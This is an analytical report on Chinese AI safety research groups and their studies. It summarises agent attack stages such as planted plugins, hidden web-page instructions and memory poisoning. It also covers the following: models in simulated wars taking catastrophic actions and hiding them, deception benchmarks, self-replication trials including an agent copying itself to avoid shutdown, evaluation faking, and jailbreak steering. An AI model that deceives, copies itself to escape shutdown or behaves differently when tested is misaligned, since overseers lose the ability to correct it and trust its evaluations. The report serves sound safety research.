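"Tsinghua" in a news story about AI safety can mean any of half a dozen bodies with different staff and different roles. The five most important are described below.

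| Unit | Leading figures | Part in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Computer Science and Technology | Huang Minlie, Zhu Jun | Safety tests, attacks on models and defences |
| College of AI | Andrew Yao (dean), Dong Yinpeng | Safety benchmarks, and a safety hub since July 2026 |
| Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) | Andrew Yao (dean), Xu Wei | Experiments on agents in high-stakes decisions |
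| Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) | Zhang Ya-Qin (founding dean) | Dialogues with foreign scientists |
| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | Xue Lan (dean) | Policy research and diplomacy |

Some of the five bodies share senior people, so outsiders understandably treat them as one. Yao, a Turing Award winner, is dean of two of them, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In 2024 he also chaired the academic committee of a third, the policy institute, and Zhang was a member, according to a notice about a joint article in *Science* (Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024)). But a seat on an academic committee is weak evidence that the policy institute has any say in what the computer scientists test.

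The College of AI opened on 27 April 2024 and, because it started from scratch, first appointed professors from elsewhere in Tsinghua as adjuncts, Yao said in a speech that Tsinghua University published. In August 2026 he told new graduate students that the college had hired 26 young full-time faculty and that 14 had arrived, according to OhmyNews. Papers may therefore carry the college's name when the work began in another department. Dong Yinpeng, for example, took his bachelor's degree and doctorate in the computer science department, stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher, and moved to the college as an assistant professor in February 2025, according to his Tsinghua staff page, *Yinpeng DONG*.

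I-AIIG, the policy institute, mostly brings people together. On 8 July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting on frontier AI in Geneva for more than 40 senior people from governments, international organisations, universities and companies, according to I-AIIG (2026). It also hosts a centre on ethical and responsible AI, announced in I-AIIG's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Launch the UNU Hub* (2026). The centre is easy to confuse with the College of AI's safety hub, which opened three months later in the same city and has a different purpose.

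CnAISDA draws on several of these units. IIIS and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy were among the co-hosts of its evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure in Shanghai on 18 July, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

### The safety hub

The best account of the hub comes from Labenz, who attended the launch a few days before the World AI Conference. He found no English coverage of it, so what follows relies heavily on his memory.

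The hub has a founding board of five, including a European professor who is moving to Beijing to help run it. Speakers repeatedly named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) as models for the hub. Both give safety researchers from different organisations a place to work side by side. The Tsinghua speakers had counted about sixteen such hubs worldwide and wanted theirs to be among the best. They plan to host foreign researchers for residencies and to pay for their own students to spend time at hubs abroad.

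Researchers also presented work that day, and their slides credited Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. These organisations study deception, autonomous agents and loss of control, so the hub's founders evidently want it to work on frontier risks as well as content security. However, people launching an international hub would naturally show work that their foreign guests recognise.

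It is unclear who funds the hub. Labenz heard that the money came from neither the government nor the university, and guessed that it was philanthropic. If so, the hub is an exception to the general shortage of private money for safety research in China. It is still part of a state university, which can give donor-funded work a legal status that a new nonprofit would struggle to get. Most Chinese charitable money comes from companies, so the donor could easily be a technology firm. If an AI developer is paying, researchers at the hub might find it awkward to study some topics, such as the developer's own undisclosed test results. Outsiders can't judge whether this is a problem until the hub names its donors.

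### How Tsinghua researchers test agents

*Agent-SafetyBench* (2024), by Zhang Zhexin and colleagues in Huang Minlie's group in Tsinghua's computer science department, tests whether an agent will do harm with the tools it has, whereas most chatbot tests look for harmful text. Its 2,000 test cases, set in 349 simulated environments, cover eight kinds of harm, including data leaks, loss of property and physical injury. They also cover ten ways an agent can fail, such as calling a tool before it has the information it needs, ignoring a restriction, or trusting a tool's output without checking it.

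Zhang and colleagues tested 16 agents, and none scored above 60% for safety. They traced the failures to agents using tools unreliably and often not noticing that an action was risky. Instructing the agents to be careful wasn't enough to fix either weakness.

The 60% figure depends on the mix of cases, which the designers chose to be difficult, and on the 2024 models the agents ran on, so it isn't the probability that an agent will behave safely in an office. The list of failures will stay useful longer. Most are mistakes a careless employee might make, and they don't require hostile intent from the model. An agent that got better at its job would probably score higher on many of these cases without any safety training.

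Xu Wei's group at IIIS studied capable agents that knowingly cause harm. *Nuclear Deployed*, a March 2025 paper with contributors from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (which Yao also leads), put agents in charge of decisions in scenarios such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the team ran 14,400 simulations across 12 models. Many models chose a catastrophic action on their own and then tried to cover it up. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous and more prone to deception.

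This result is hard to reconcile with the hope that better reasoning makes models safer, which underlies Shanghai AI Laboratory's training. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the Shanghai researchers trained for safety and reasoning together, while Xu's group tested models as their developers had released them. Simulated wars also have a weakness as evidence, since a model may treat the scenario as fiction, in which launching a missile is just the next step in the story. The cover-ups are harder to dismiss because a model that is only playing along has less reason to hide what it did, although a story about a rogue commander may well include a cover-up too.

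The work on OpenClaw is about attackers. AI Safety in China lists a "five-layer lifecycle security framework" from Tsinghua and Ant Group among the technical responses to the agent's spread. The paper, *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), divides an agent's operation into initialisation, input, inference, decision and execution, and looks for threats at each stage:

- At initialisation, the agent may load a plugin that an attacker has tampered with.
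- At input, it may read a web page that contains hidden instructions.
- During inference, false entries in its memory may distort its reasoning.
- At the decision stage, its plan may drift away from what the user asked for.
- At execution, it may run a harmful command with the user's own permissions.

The researchers divided the work into stages because an attack can begin in one and do its damage in another. A poisoned web page can leave a false note in the agent's memory on Monday, and the agent may act on that note on Friday, when a filter on incoming text would find nothing suspicious. The researchers concluded that defences guarding a single point can't deal with such attacks.

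The paper's evidence consists of case studies on one agent, so it shows that the attacks are possible but not how common they are. TC260's report on agents, published the same spring, divides the work in much the same way. Ant Group runs one of China's two big payment systems and has a clear reason to care about agents with permission to spend money, but that doesn't mean Ant chose the topic. OpenClaw was widely discussed at the time, and the paper would have been worth writing without a company's involvement.

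### Two benchmarks called DeceptionBench

*DeceptionBench: A Comprehensive Benchmark for AI Deception Behaviors in Real-world Scenarios* (October 2025) has authors from both Beihang University and Tsinghua, though it is often counted as a Tsinghua paper. Its first author, Huang Yao, and its last, Wei Xingxing, are at Beihang, which is also in Beijing. Dong Yinpeng is the senior author from Tsinghua. Under Concordia AI's rule, which is based on the last two or three authors, both universities would get credit.

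The benchmark has 150 scenarios in economics, healthcare, education, social life and entertainment, which yield more than 1,000 test samples. Huang and colleagues varied the model's motive for deceiving, which was either to benefit itself or to please the user, and the pressure on it, which could be neutral, a promised reward or a threat. Some tests ran over several turns and gave the model feedback on its earlier answers. Deception increased under rewards and pressure, and it occurred in both reasoning models and ordinary ones.

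A model that is honest when nothing depends on the answer may lie when something does, and a tester who uses only neutral questions would miss the lie. The weak point is the word "deception", which implies that the model believes one thing and says another. A model that flatters a user may have no settled view to hide. Telling whether a model is hiding a view or has none requires independent evidence of what it "thinks", such as its reasoning or its answer to the same question without the pressure, though both are imperfect.

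Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University had released a different benchmark, also called DeceptionBench, five months earlier, so a DeceptionBench score is ambiguous unless the citation specifies which one was used.

Dong's benchmark for deception continues his earlier work on finding what makes models fail. He made his name with the Momentum Iterative Method, a 2018 technique for altering an image slightly so that a classifier misreads it, even when the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. The method has more than 3,600 citations, according to his staff page. He later built MultiTrust, which tests models that handle images, and T2VSafetyBench, which tests video generators.

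According to the same page, the group's method for strengthening safety through reasoning was "applied to the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1". This probably refers to *RealSafe-R1* (2025), for which Dong and other researchers retrained the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 on about 15,000 examples in which the model reasons its way to a refusal. If so, the quoted phrase does not mean that DeepSeek used the method, and retraining a downloaded copy does not change the model that DeepSeek provides to its users.

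### Peking University's alignment group

Yang Yaodong, of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, leads the university's best-known alignment group and has also held a position at BAAI. His background is in reinforcement learning, and the group began by studying how to train a model to be helpful without also training it to help with crimes.

Ordinary training on human feedback combines the two in one score. If raters prefer detailed answers, the model may learn to give a detailed answer to a question about poisons. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates them. Raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, and the researchers train a reward model R on the first set of judgements and a cost model C on the second. The language model, with parameters θ, then has to solve

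maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ 0,

where J_R is the average reward of its answers and J_C the average cost, with zero as the limit on harm. In practice the algorithm minimises −J_R(θ) + λJ_C(θ). The weight λ rises whenever the answers are too harmful and falls when they are comfortably below the limit, so nobody has to guess in advance how much helpfulness a given amount of safety is worth. After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers on the team's test set fell from about 53% to under 3%.

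The method's main weakness is that its limit applies to the average, so a model could satisfy it with many very safe answers and a few terrible ones. That might be tolerable for rude language, but not for instructions on making a pathogen, where even one answer is unacceptable.

BeaverTails, the dataset behind this work, has safety labels on more than 330,000 question-answer pairs in 14 categories, including self-harm, terrorism, privacy and controversial political topics. All the categories concern what a chatbot might say to a user, and a developer preparing for a CAC review could use most of them.

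The group then studied whether such training lasts. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2024), which later won a best-paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, found that aligned models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to be safe and then trained it on a small amount of unsafe data, it quickly became unsafe. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. If this holds for today's models, anyone with a model's weights can easily remove its safety training, and removing it becomes easier as models grow. This should worry Chinese developers more than most, because so many of them publish their weights.

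Two other projects deal with oversight, meaning how people or weaker systems can supervise a model that may be better than they are. One of them, *Aligner* (2024), trains a small model to correct a larger model's answers. The 7-billion-parameter version improved harmlessness by an average of 23.8% across 11 models of different sizes. A small corrector can fix a visibly bad answer, but it probably can't handle the harder case of an answer whose errors are too complex for it to detect.

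*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) introduced the Peking DeceptionBench. It describes training a reasoning model, through rewards, to check its own chain of thought for deceptive strategies before it answers. The paper reports that this reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8% on average without making the model worse at its tasks. As with SafeWork-R1, such training may only teach a model to write reasoning that looks clean, so part of the drop could be deception that went undetected. Testing the trained model in situations where deception shows up in its actions, such as changing a file and then denying it, would show whether this happened.

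In two years the group moved from studying harmful chatbot output to studying deception by models. This shift closely matches the one in the international field, and it began before any of the official programmes had called for work on deception.

Peking University researchers outside Yang's group found that DeepSeek-R1 could get stuck in its own reasoning, according to ChinAI. A short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree started a chain of thought that the model couldn't end, and random garbled characters could do the same. An attacker could use this to run up a company's computing bill. This flaw is more mundane than deception and far easier to verify.

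### BAAI and the international dialogues

It's unclear how much BAAI gets from the science ministry and from the city, or how much it spends on safety, so BAAI can't be compared with Shanghai AI Laboratory by budget.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has expanded its safety research. In May 2026 it released FlagSafe, a platform that collects several research projects on the security of large models, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). The platform covers attacks on models ("red team"), defences ("blue team") and the study of what happens inside a model ("white box"). Taibo names Peking University, Beihang, Shanghai Jiao Tong and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners, but not Tsinghua. Companies pay for the attack and defence work, but the white-box work is the most promising for frontier risks, because tests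 that only examine a model's answers are of little use when the model conceals things.

BAAI has had more influence by bringing people together. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* also credited it with technical research and standards work, but recommended it to foreign governments as a partner for international cooperation.

Bengio, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety near Oxford in October 2023. Two of the four founders are from Tsinghua and none is from BAAI, although the BAAI adviser Zhang Hongjiang signed the first statement, according to Tsinghua University. BAAI's main contribution was hosting the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. The scientists there agreed on the five red lines that Shanghai AI Laboratory later put into its AI-45° law. This is an unusually clear example of a meeting with no official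 authority shaping a laboratory's tests.

Meetings followed in Venice, Shanghai and London, where the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford institute organised the April 2026 meeting. The London statement warned that groups with limited technical ability might acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It called for countries to cooperate against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. Three of the 2024 red lines instead concerned what an AI might do by itself, a subject on which governments find it harder to agree than on terrorists and hackers.

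### The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

This institute, which calls itself Beijing-AISI, is not a branch of the national safety institute, although its name suggests it is. Concordia AI does not list it among the eight founding members of CnAISDA. However, its director, Zeng Yi, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which is a founding member, so Beijing-AISI is less separate from CnAISDA than the membership list suggests. It is not known whether Beijing-AISI was invited to join or why it stayed out. The reason may be that two bodies claiming to be China's counterpart to the British institute would have confused foreign governments.

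Beijing-AISI says it monitors risks, evaluates models, builds safeguards and studies ethics. It is also building what it calls safe foundation models. One of its listed projects, Jailbreak Antidote, changes a model's behaviour while the model is running. The researchers found a consistent difference between a model's internal state when it refuses a request and when it answers one, and they shift the state towards refusal to make the model more cautious. Adjusting about 5% of the values in that state worked as well as adjusting all of them. They tested this on nine models against ten kinds of jailbreak. An operator can make the model more cautious for a children's app or less cautious for a chemist without retraining it. Someone who has downloaded the model could presumably use the same method to weaken its refusals.

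The institute responded to OpenClaw with a security audit tool, which AI Safety in China lists next to the Tsinghua–Ant framework. Researchers and standards committees can use the framework to organise threats, while the tool is for people who have already installed the agent and want to know whether their installation is safe. An audit of this sort can find dangerous settings, but an agent with perfect settings may still misread what its user wants.

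Zeng is also affiliated with the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment, a city-recognised laboratory led by the Institute of Automation, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. Superalignment means keeping control of AI systems that are much more capable than people. According to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, the laboratory belongs to the "Collaborative Innovation Matrix for AI Safety Governance", which the city announced at the Zhongguancun Forum. The university's *Laboratory Profile* says the laboratory aims to guide superintelligence towards "harmonious coexistence with humanity".

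Whatever the sums involved, a local government has publicly backed research on loss of control, which the national funding calls of 2026 did not do. City recognition can help a researcher defend an unusual topic to a university, but it may also be only symbolic.

### City, campus and start-up

Most of these institutions are in Haidian, a district in north-west Beijing with more than 2,000 AI companies and over 90,000 AI workers, according to City News Service's *Yau Mathematics and AI Lab Alliance Launched at Tsinghua University*. The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026) describes Tsinghua as the institution behind Zhipu and many other start-ups. Tech Buzz China's *DONG Yuxiao (董昱潇)* (2026) lists Dong as both an associate professor at Tsinghua and a member of Zhipu, where he works on the company's GLM models.

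Dong Yinpeng, the assistant professor at the College of AI, is very likely also the chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun. The chief scientist has the same name and also works on finding weaknesses in models, but neither the Global Times's coverage of Fangcun nor the university's staff page mentions the other job.

If Fangcun's Dong and the Tsinghua Dong are the same person, the company could be influencing the research. In Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*, Fangcun's Dong argued that finding and fixing flaws in finished products is "becoming increasingly inadequate" because models change too fast, and that developers should build safety in from the start. This view would suit a company that hopes to sell to developers throughout the life of a model, but a researcher might also sincerely reach it after years of attacking models. The Tsinghua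 Dong was already attacking image classifiers in 2018, long before there was a market for testing chatbots, so a company would be a way to sell expertise he already had.

Commercial ties more plausibly affect which part of a problem gets attention. A nearby firm can use a list of the ways agents misuse tools, and may supply data, computing power and jobs for students. No firm in Haidian needs a study of whether a model would launch a missile and lie about it. Xu's group did one anyway, so commercial demand clearly does not decide what gets studied, at least for a group backed by Yao's institutes. A junior professor with less backing might choose differently.

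Researchers may also be lenient towards companies their colleagues founded. Published benchmarks reduce this risk, because rivals can rerun a Tsinghua group's test cases and check whether they favour GLM. But a benchmark can't reveal problems that nobody designs a test for. Studies of how a developer uses its own unreleased models, or of whether it ignored a warning before a launch, need the company's cooperation, and the researchers close enough to ask for it also have the most to lose by publishing a bad result.

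## Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities

The best-known safety papers from Fudan University use models that anyone can download, which researchers can study without a developer's cooperation. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has attracted fewer headlines but has done more work on everyday failures of agents. Both Shanghai universities share people with Shanghai AI Laboratory and publish papers with it.

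### Two groups at Fudan

Fudan's language-processing researchers came to safety research through building and testing language models. They helped Shanghai AI Laboratory make FLAMES, the evaluation that covers both harmlessness and Chinese values, and later wrote ToolSword, which tests for safety problems when models use tools. Such evaluations give a model awkward requests and score its responses, and a company preparing for a CAC review needs very similar tests.

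The other group, led by Yang Min in the School of Computer Science, worked on software security before it turned to frontier models. Security researchers look for the worst thing that someone can make a system do, measure how often it happens, and disclose it so that somebody has to fix it. They consider a system insecure even if an attack works only once in ten tries. This approach explains much of the strength of the group's AI papers and most of the criticism of them.

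### Models that copy themselves

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). They connected each model to a program that let it type commands on a computer, and told it to create a running copy of itself on the same device. A trial succeeded if the copy worked, kept running and didn't depend on the original.

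Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. With so few trials, two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so the result is weak evidence that Qwen is better. Neither model refused. In three trials Llama never found a way to do the task, and in one failed trial an agent shut down its own model because it suspected a conflict between programs.

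The team chose open models because a copy of a closed one, such as OpenAI's o1, would still depend on the company's server. At first they copied compressed versions of the models between two machines with mid-range graphics chips. For safety, they then moved to a single isolated server with eight NVIDIA A100 chips, where they measured the published success rates. A university group can afford equipment on that scale, which is one reason Fudan could study this risk without an industrial budget.

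The paper bases its claim to be first on reports from OpenAI and Google that their stronger models couldn't do this. Pan and colleagues say they followed the same method with a slightly better agent program, which made the model plan further ahead and list what it didn't yet know. If so, the companies' reassuring results may have been partly due to weaker tools. A security researcher would expect this, since one tester's failure to break into a system is weak evidence that nobody can.

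But the tasks also differed, according to a comparison on the Fudan University team's project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*. The tests by DeepMind, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR involved obtaining computing resources, for example through a cloud account or a Bitcoin wallet. In Fudan's 2024 trials, the AI started on a machine that already had room for the copy, in a folder that held the model and scripts for starting it. Pan and colleagues left the harder case, in which an AI earns money and rents its own computers, to future work.

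In a forum thread named after the paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), one commenter, who admitted to only skimming the paper, saw "no unexpected capability" in copying a model's files and starting them up. Another pointed out that ordinary computer viruses have always copied themselves, and argued that they are manageable because they stop working once someone patches the flaw they exploit and because copying gives them no new abilities. This commenter thought the Fudan agents made no significant advance on either point and would be easy to shut down.

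I think the critics are right about the red line. System administrators routinely start copies of programs, and self-replication would become dangerous when a model got onto a machine without permission. The paper does show that two widely used models had the basic technical skills for the rest of the process, and that their developers hadn't trained them to decline. Pan and colleagues concluded that developers should work on what models do as well as what they say. This recommendation was pointed because China's rules then dealt mainly with content.

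In the shutdown experiment, the researchers played a "bad actor" who had planted code in the agent's program. When someone tried to shut the agent down, this code ordered it to copy itself first. The agent obeyed, and the copy survived. The attack is plausible, but the result is less alarming than the experiment's name suggests, because the agent was following the attacker's order rather than trying to avoid being switched off.

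### The follow-up and the publicity

Three months later, the team answered some of these objections in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They tested 32 models and required each agent to get through a login before it could copy itself to a separate target. For safety, the target was a software container, a sealed-off environment that imitates another machine. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

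The list included three InternLM models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which left its own models out of its 2026 risk report. In this case, an outside group tested them for a frontier risk.

The follow-up also describes an agent working on an unrelated task that noticed people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. This is much closer to loss of control than the planted code of 2024. Successful runs show that the behaviour is possible, but a developer also needs to know how often it happens and how strongly the situation pushed the agent towards it.

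Fudan's project page presents "the first self-replicating AI" as a breakthrough that could help with planetary exploration and synthetic biology, but it also warns of existential risk. It lists coverage in Forbes and The Independent, reports that an adviser to the British prime minister voiced concern to the team, and mentions discussions with DeepMind and Anthropic at the 2025 Paris summit. It calls CeSIA, a French non-profit whose director endorsed the finding, the "France AI Safety Institute", which makes the endorsement sound official.

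In ordinary security research, someone who finds a hole in a phone's software tells the manufacturer and waits for the repair before publishing. This doesn't work for a model that millions of people have downloaded, because nobody can recall it. The Fudan team published anyway, and its first paper includes a full log of a successful run. The paper also suggests removing material about agent programs from future training data, though it concedes that this would hurt coding ability. Developers would now have to remove the log as well.

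The topic came from abroad. The project page cites the 2017 Asilomar principles, the scientists' statement on red lines and the Seoul summit, and the first paper starts from the risk lists of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. No Chinese funder issued a call for this work during the period.

### Self-replication since 2024

Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory studied whether models copy themselves without being told to, and concluded in 2025 that the ability to self-replicate doesn't by itself indicate risk. This is a fair criticism of Fudan's 2024 headline. But the Fudan work had to come first, because nobody could have measured a model's inclination to copy itself if it lacked the ability.

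In June 2026, Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reported on a preprint describing a worm that uses AI to learn as it spreads. Its makers wrote that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical". David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who wasn't directly involved, called it a wake-up call. The preprint had not been peer reviewed. If the findings hold up, they weaken the critics' first reason for calm, that self-copying programs stop working when someone patches the flaw they exploit. However, a worm that people build and release is a case of misuse, not evidence that a model would escape on its own initiative.

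### Do models behave better in a test?

The group's other well-known study, *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026), began when the researchers noticed by chance, during an ordinary safety test, that a reasoning model sometimes recognised it was being tested and then behaved more safely. They examined this behaviour in 17 models. They gave the models harmful requests in a range of scenarios and used an automatic monitor to check the models' reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test. They then compared how often each model recognised the test with how often it answered safely.

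The strongest results concern memory. Without it, models recognised the test 21.7% of the time and responded safely 35.9% of the time. With a record of earlier evaluations, recognition rose to 55.3%, about 2.55 times as high, and safe responses rose to 64.1%. An ordinary conversation history had no similar effect. The abstract on the preprint's web page still gives 2.3 times and 19% for these results, so summaries that rely on it don't match the revised paper.

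To test whether recognising an evaluation causes the change, the researchers added a statement to the start of the model's own reasoning saying that this was an evaluation. Safe responses rose by about 30 percentage points on average. In one scenario, the rate for two reasoning models, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, rose from under 10% to nearly 100%. This shows that the idea of a test can greatly change a model's behaviour. It doesn't quite prove that models behave the same way when they reach the idea unaided, because a model whose reasoning begins with "this is a safety evaluation" may simply continue the text in the obvious way, with a refusal.

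The claim that reasoning makes the problem worse is based on two pairs of models. Each pair consists of an ordinary model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the ordinary one on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how many percentage points each model's results changed when it received the record of past evaluations.

| Model | Rise in recognition | Rise in safe responses |
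|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.0 | 17.6 |
| Its reasoning counterpart | 50.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 9.6 | 39.9 |
| Its reasoning counterpart | 24.3 | 22.0 |

On average, recognition rose 32.6 points more in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones, which Fan and colleagues treat as a sign of stronger behavioural adjustment. But safe responses rose only 1.5 points more, an average of two opposite results. The reasoning version of Llama improved by about 21 points more than the ordinary version, while the reasoning version of Qwen improved by about 18 points less. In a second comparison, between two other scenarios, the reasoning models gained more on both measures, by 18.8 points for recognition and 12.8 for safety.

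The oddest result is in the top row, where Llama 3.3 became much safer without writing more often that it had noticed a test. The model may have recognized tests without writing so, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor can miss this. Or the record of past evaluations, which is full of harmful requests, may have made the model more careful, in which case "faking" is the wrong word.

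Reasoning models notice tests more often and usually respond more safely when they do, but the study doesn't establish that they are deliberately acting safer for the test. The paper lists the mechanism as unknown, and the experiments covered only refusals of harmful requests. The effect was almost absent in models below 32 billion parameters, so tests on small, cheap models would miss it.

Other groups' results are mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* located the signals inside open models that correspond to test awareness and turned them up or down. Safety changed considerably, but in different directions for different models. *Propensities Please* (2026) put 13 openly available reasoning models, five of them Chinese, in situations where misbehaving would save them from a threat such as being decommissioned. The models knew they were in a test, but none behaved well mainly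 for that reason. They mostly either declined to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved anyway. These situations test something different from Fudan's harmful requests, and a model could easily fake good behavior in one and not in the other. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, had found early signs of test awareness in Chinese models.

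The finding matters for regulation even if no model is scheming. Companies applying for approval submit their models' scores on a long list of test questions, and a model that recognises the questions will appear safer in testing than it is with customers. Labenz matched both Fudan papers with Western counterparts, this one with Anthropic's work on test awareness and the other with Palisade Research's work on self-replication.

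### Shanghai Jiao Tong's work on agents

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong asked early on whether a model can tell when an agent is doing something risky. *R-Judge* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, gives a model a record of the user's instruction, the agent's actions and what happened in response. The model has to say whether the agent behaved safely and identify the risk. The researchers scored its answers against human labels.

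They tested 11 models and found their awareness of risk "far from perfect". Training a model on examples of safety judgements helped a lot, but simply prompting it to do better failed. Tsinghua's Agent-SafetyBench had a similar result with prompting later that year. By 2026, prompting worked better on the best models. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiment with malicious code, one reminder nearly solved the problem for Claude and Gemini, though it did far less for Chinese models. Prompting may have failed earlier mainly because of the limits of the 2024 models.

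R-Judge tests how well a model judges records of agents' actions, and a model that does this well can still act badly as an agent. Someone who reads a finished record knows that the agent deleted the wrong folder, but the agent had to decide before that happened. The dataset is also small, because people had to write and check records from many different settings. But adding to it requires only a new record and a label, so every real accident could become a test case.

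R-Judge is still in use. *StepGuard* (August 2026), a paper on guard models that supervise agents, uses it as one of its tests, along with a newer benchmark for judging whether an agent's next action is safe before the agent takes it. The newer test is more useful to anyone running an agent, because a warning after a harmful action can only help prevent later ones. R-Judge has also been public since January 2024, so it may be in the training data of newer models, which would inflate their scores.

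The university's work on OpenClaw was more practical. Its researchers, with colleagues from CAICT and Nanjing University, disclosed a vulnerability in the agent and produced a patch, according to AI Safety in China. The newsletter doesn't describe the flaw, so its seriousness is hard to judge. Fudan's researchers also attack systems and disclose the flaws they find, but this project added a repair. Anyone can test a patch by repeating the attack, which makes this one of the few kinds of safety research where it is clear when the work is done. Patches can't fix some other flaws, such as an agent misunderstanding its user.

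Shanghai Jiao Tong also has some standing with policymakers. Song Haitao, who heads its Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, is one of two Chinese members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and has played an important part in national standards for robots. AI Safety in China describes both members as focused on applying AI and building capacity, so his seat doesn't necessarily give the university's agent researchers a voice on the panel.

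### Shared people and paper counts

Some professors at each university also hold posts at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory trains doctoral students jointly with universities, so a student can enrol at Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong and do much of the research on the laboratory's computers. Researchers from the institutions also write papers together, such as FLAMES.

Shared posts distort the counts in a way that ordinary collaboration doesn't, because a paper by a single researcher can be credited to two institutions. Suppose one paper comes from the laboratory alone, one from Fudan alone, and a third from a professor with posts at both. Each institution can then be credited with two papers, and adding the counts gives four. Splitting credit for the third paper gives each institution 1.5, which at least keeps the total at three.

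Concordia AI's rule about senior authors creates a different problem for student papers. If a Fudan student does the work and a laboratory scientist is listed last, the rule may credit the paper to the laboratory, even though the university provided the student's place and stipend. The laboratory's share of roughly one in ten Chinese frontier-safety papers is therefore better read as the share it contributed to. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, which also trains AI researchers with partner universities, complicates credit in the same way. Pan Xudong lists it alongside Fudan in *Evaluation Faking*.

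The overlap also weakens some apparent agreement between institutions, since a finding that "Fudan" and "the laboratory" both report may come from the same people. Research on self-replication is an exception. The two Fudan papers list only Fudan as an affiliation, while the later agent study lists the laboratory for all four of its authors. The two groups, which have no authors in common, tested the same risk in different ways, and the second disputed what the first had measured.

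## Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other developers

University researchers usually get a model after its release, when they can report its flaws but not fix them. The developer's staff can change the training, delay the launch or withhold the weights, though how much they can do depends partly on where in the company they work.

Most Chinese developers have put their safety staff in company-wide compliance and security departments, which check finished products against the rules. This suits the review by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which consists largely of questions and answers. It works less well for agents, because a compliance officer who finds that a coding agent cheats on its tests can add a filter or ask the researchers for help, but can't retrain the model.

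In early 2026, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, listed a Responsible AI team among its eight teams, alongside those for vision, speech and robotics. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, describes two layers of safety work at Alibaba, one in the team that builds the Qwen models and one in the company's security team.

### ByteDance's new department

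In October 2026 Seed told its staff by email that it was setting up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, according to the technology news site IT Home. Yan Lin runs it and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The Responsible AI team and some chat model staff are moving into it. The department is responsible for the safety of agents and for preventing frontier risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. UDN lists its tasks as writing specifications for how models should behave, training models to follow them, building evaluations and protective systems, and monitoring risks.

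ByteDance Seed is also advertising for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, to advance "model capabilities and safety in tandem", a goal very close to Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line. ByteDance said in a blog post that the ten were only the first hires and promised long-term investment, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. Ten is still a small number for Seed, which had nearly 100 open posts in the United States alone in February, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US*.

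Seed's promise of computing power matters more than the number of hires. Seed said the safety team would get computing and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. This would be generous if "comparable" means per researcher, and extraordinary if it means that the whole safety team gets as much as a team that trains a flagship model. ByteDance gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell which it meant or whether it keeps the promise.

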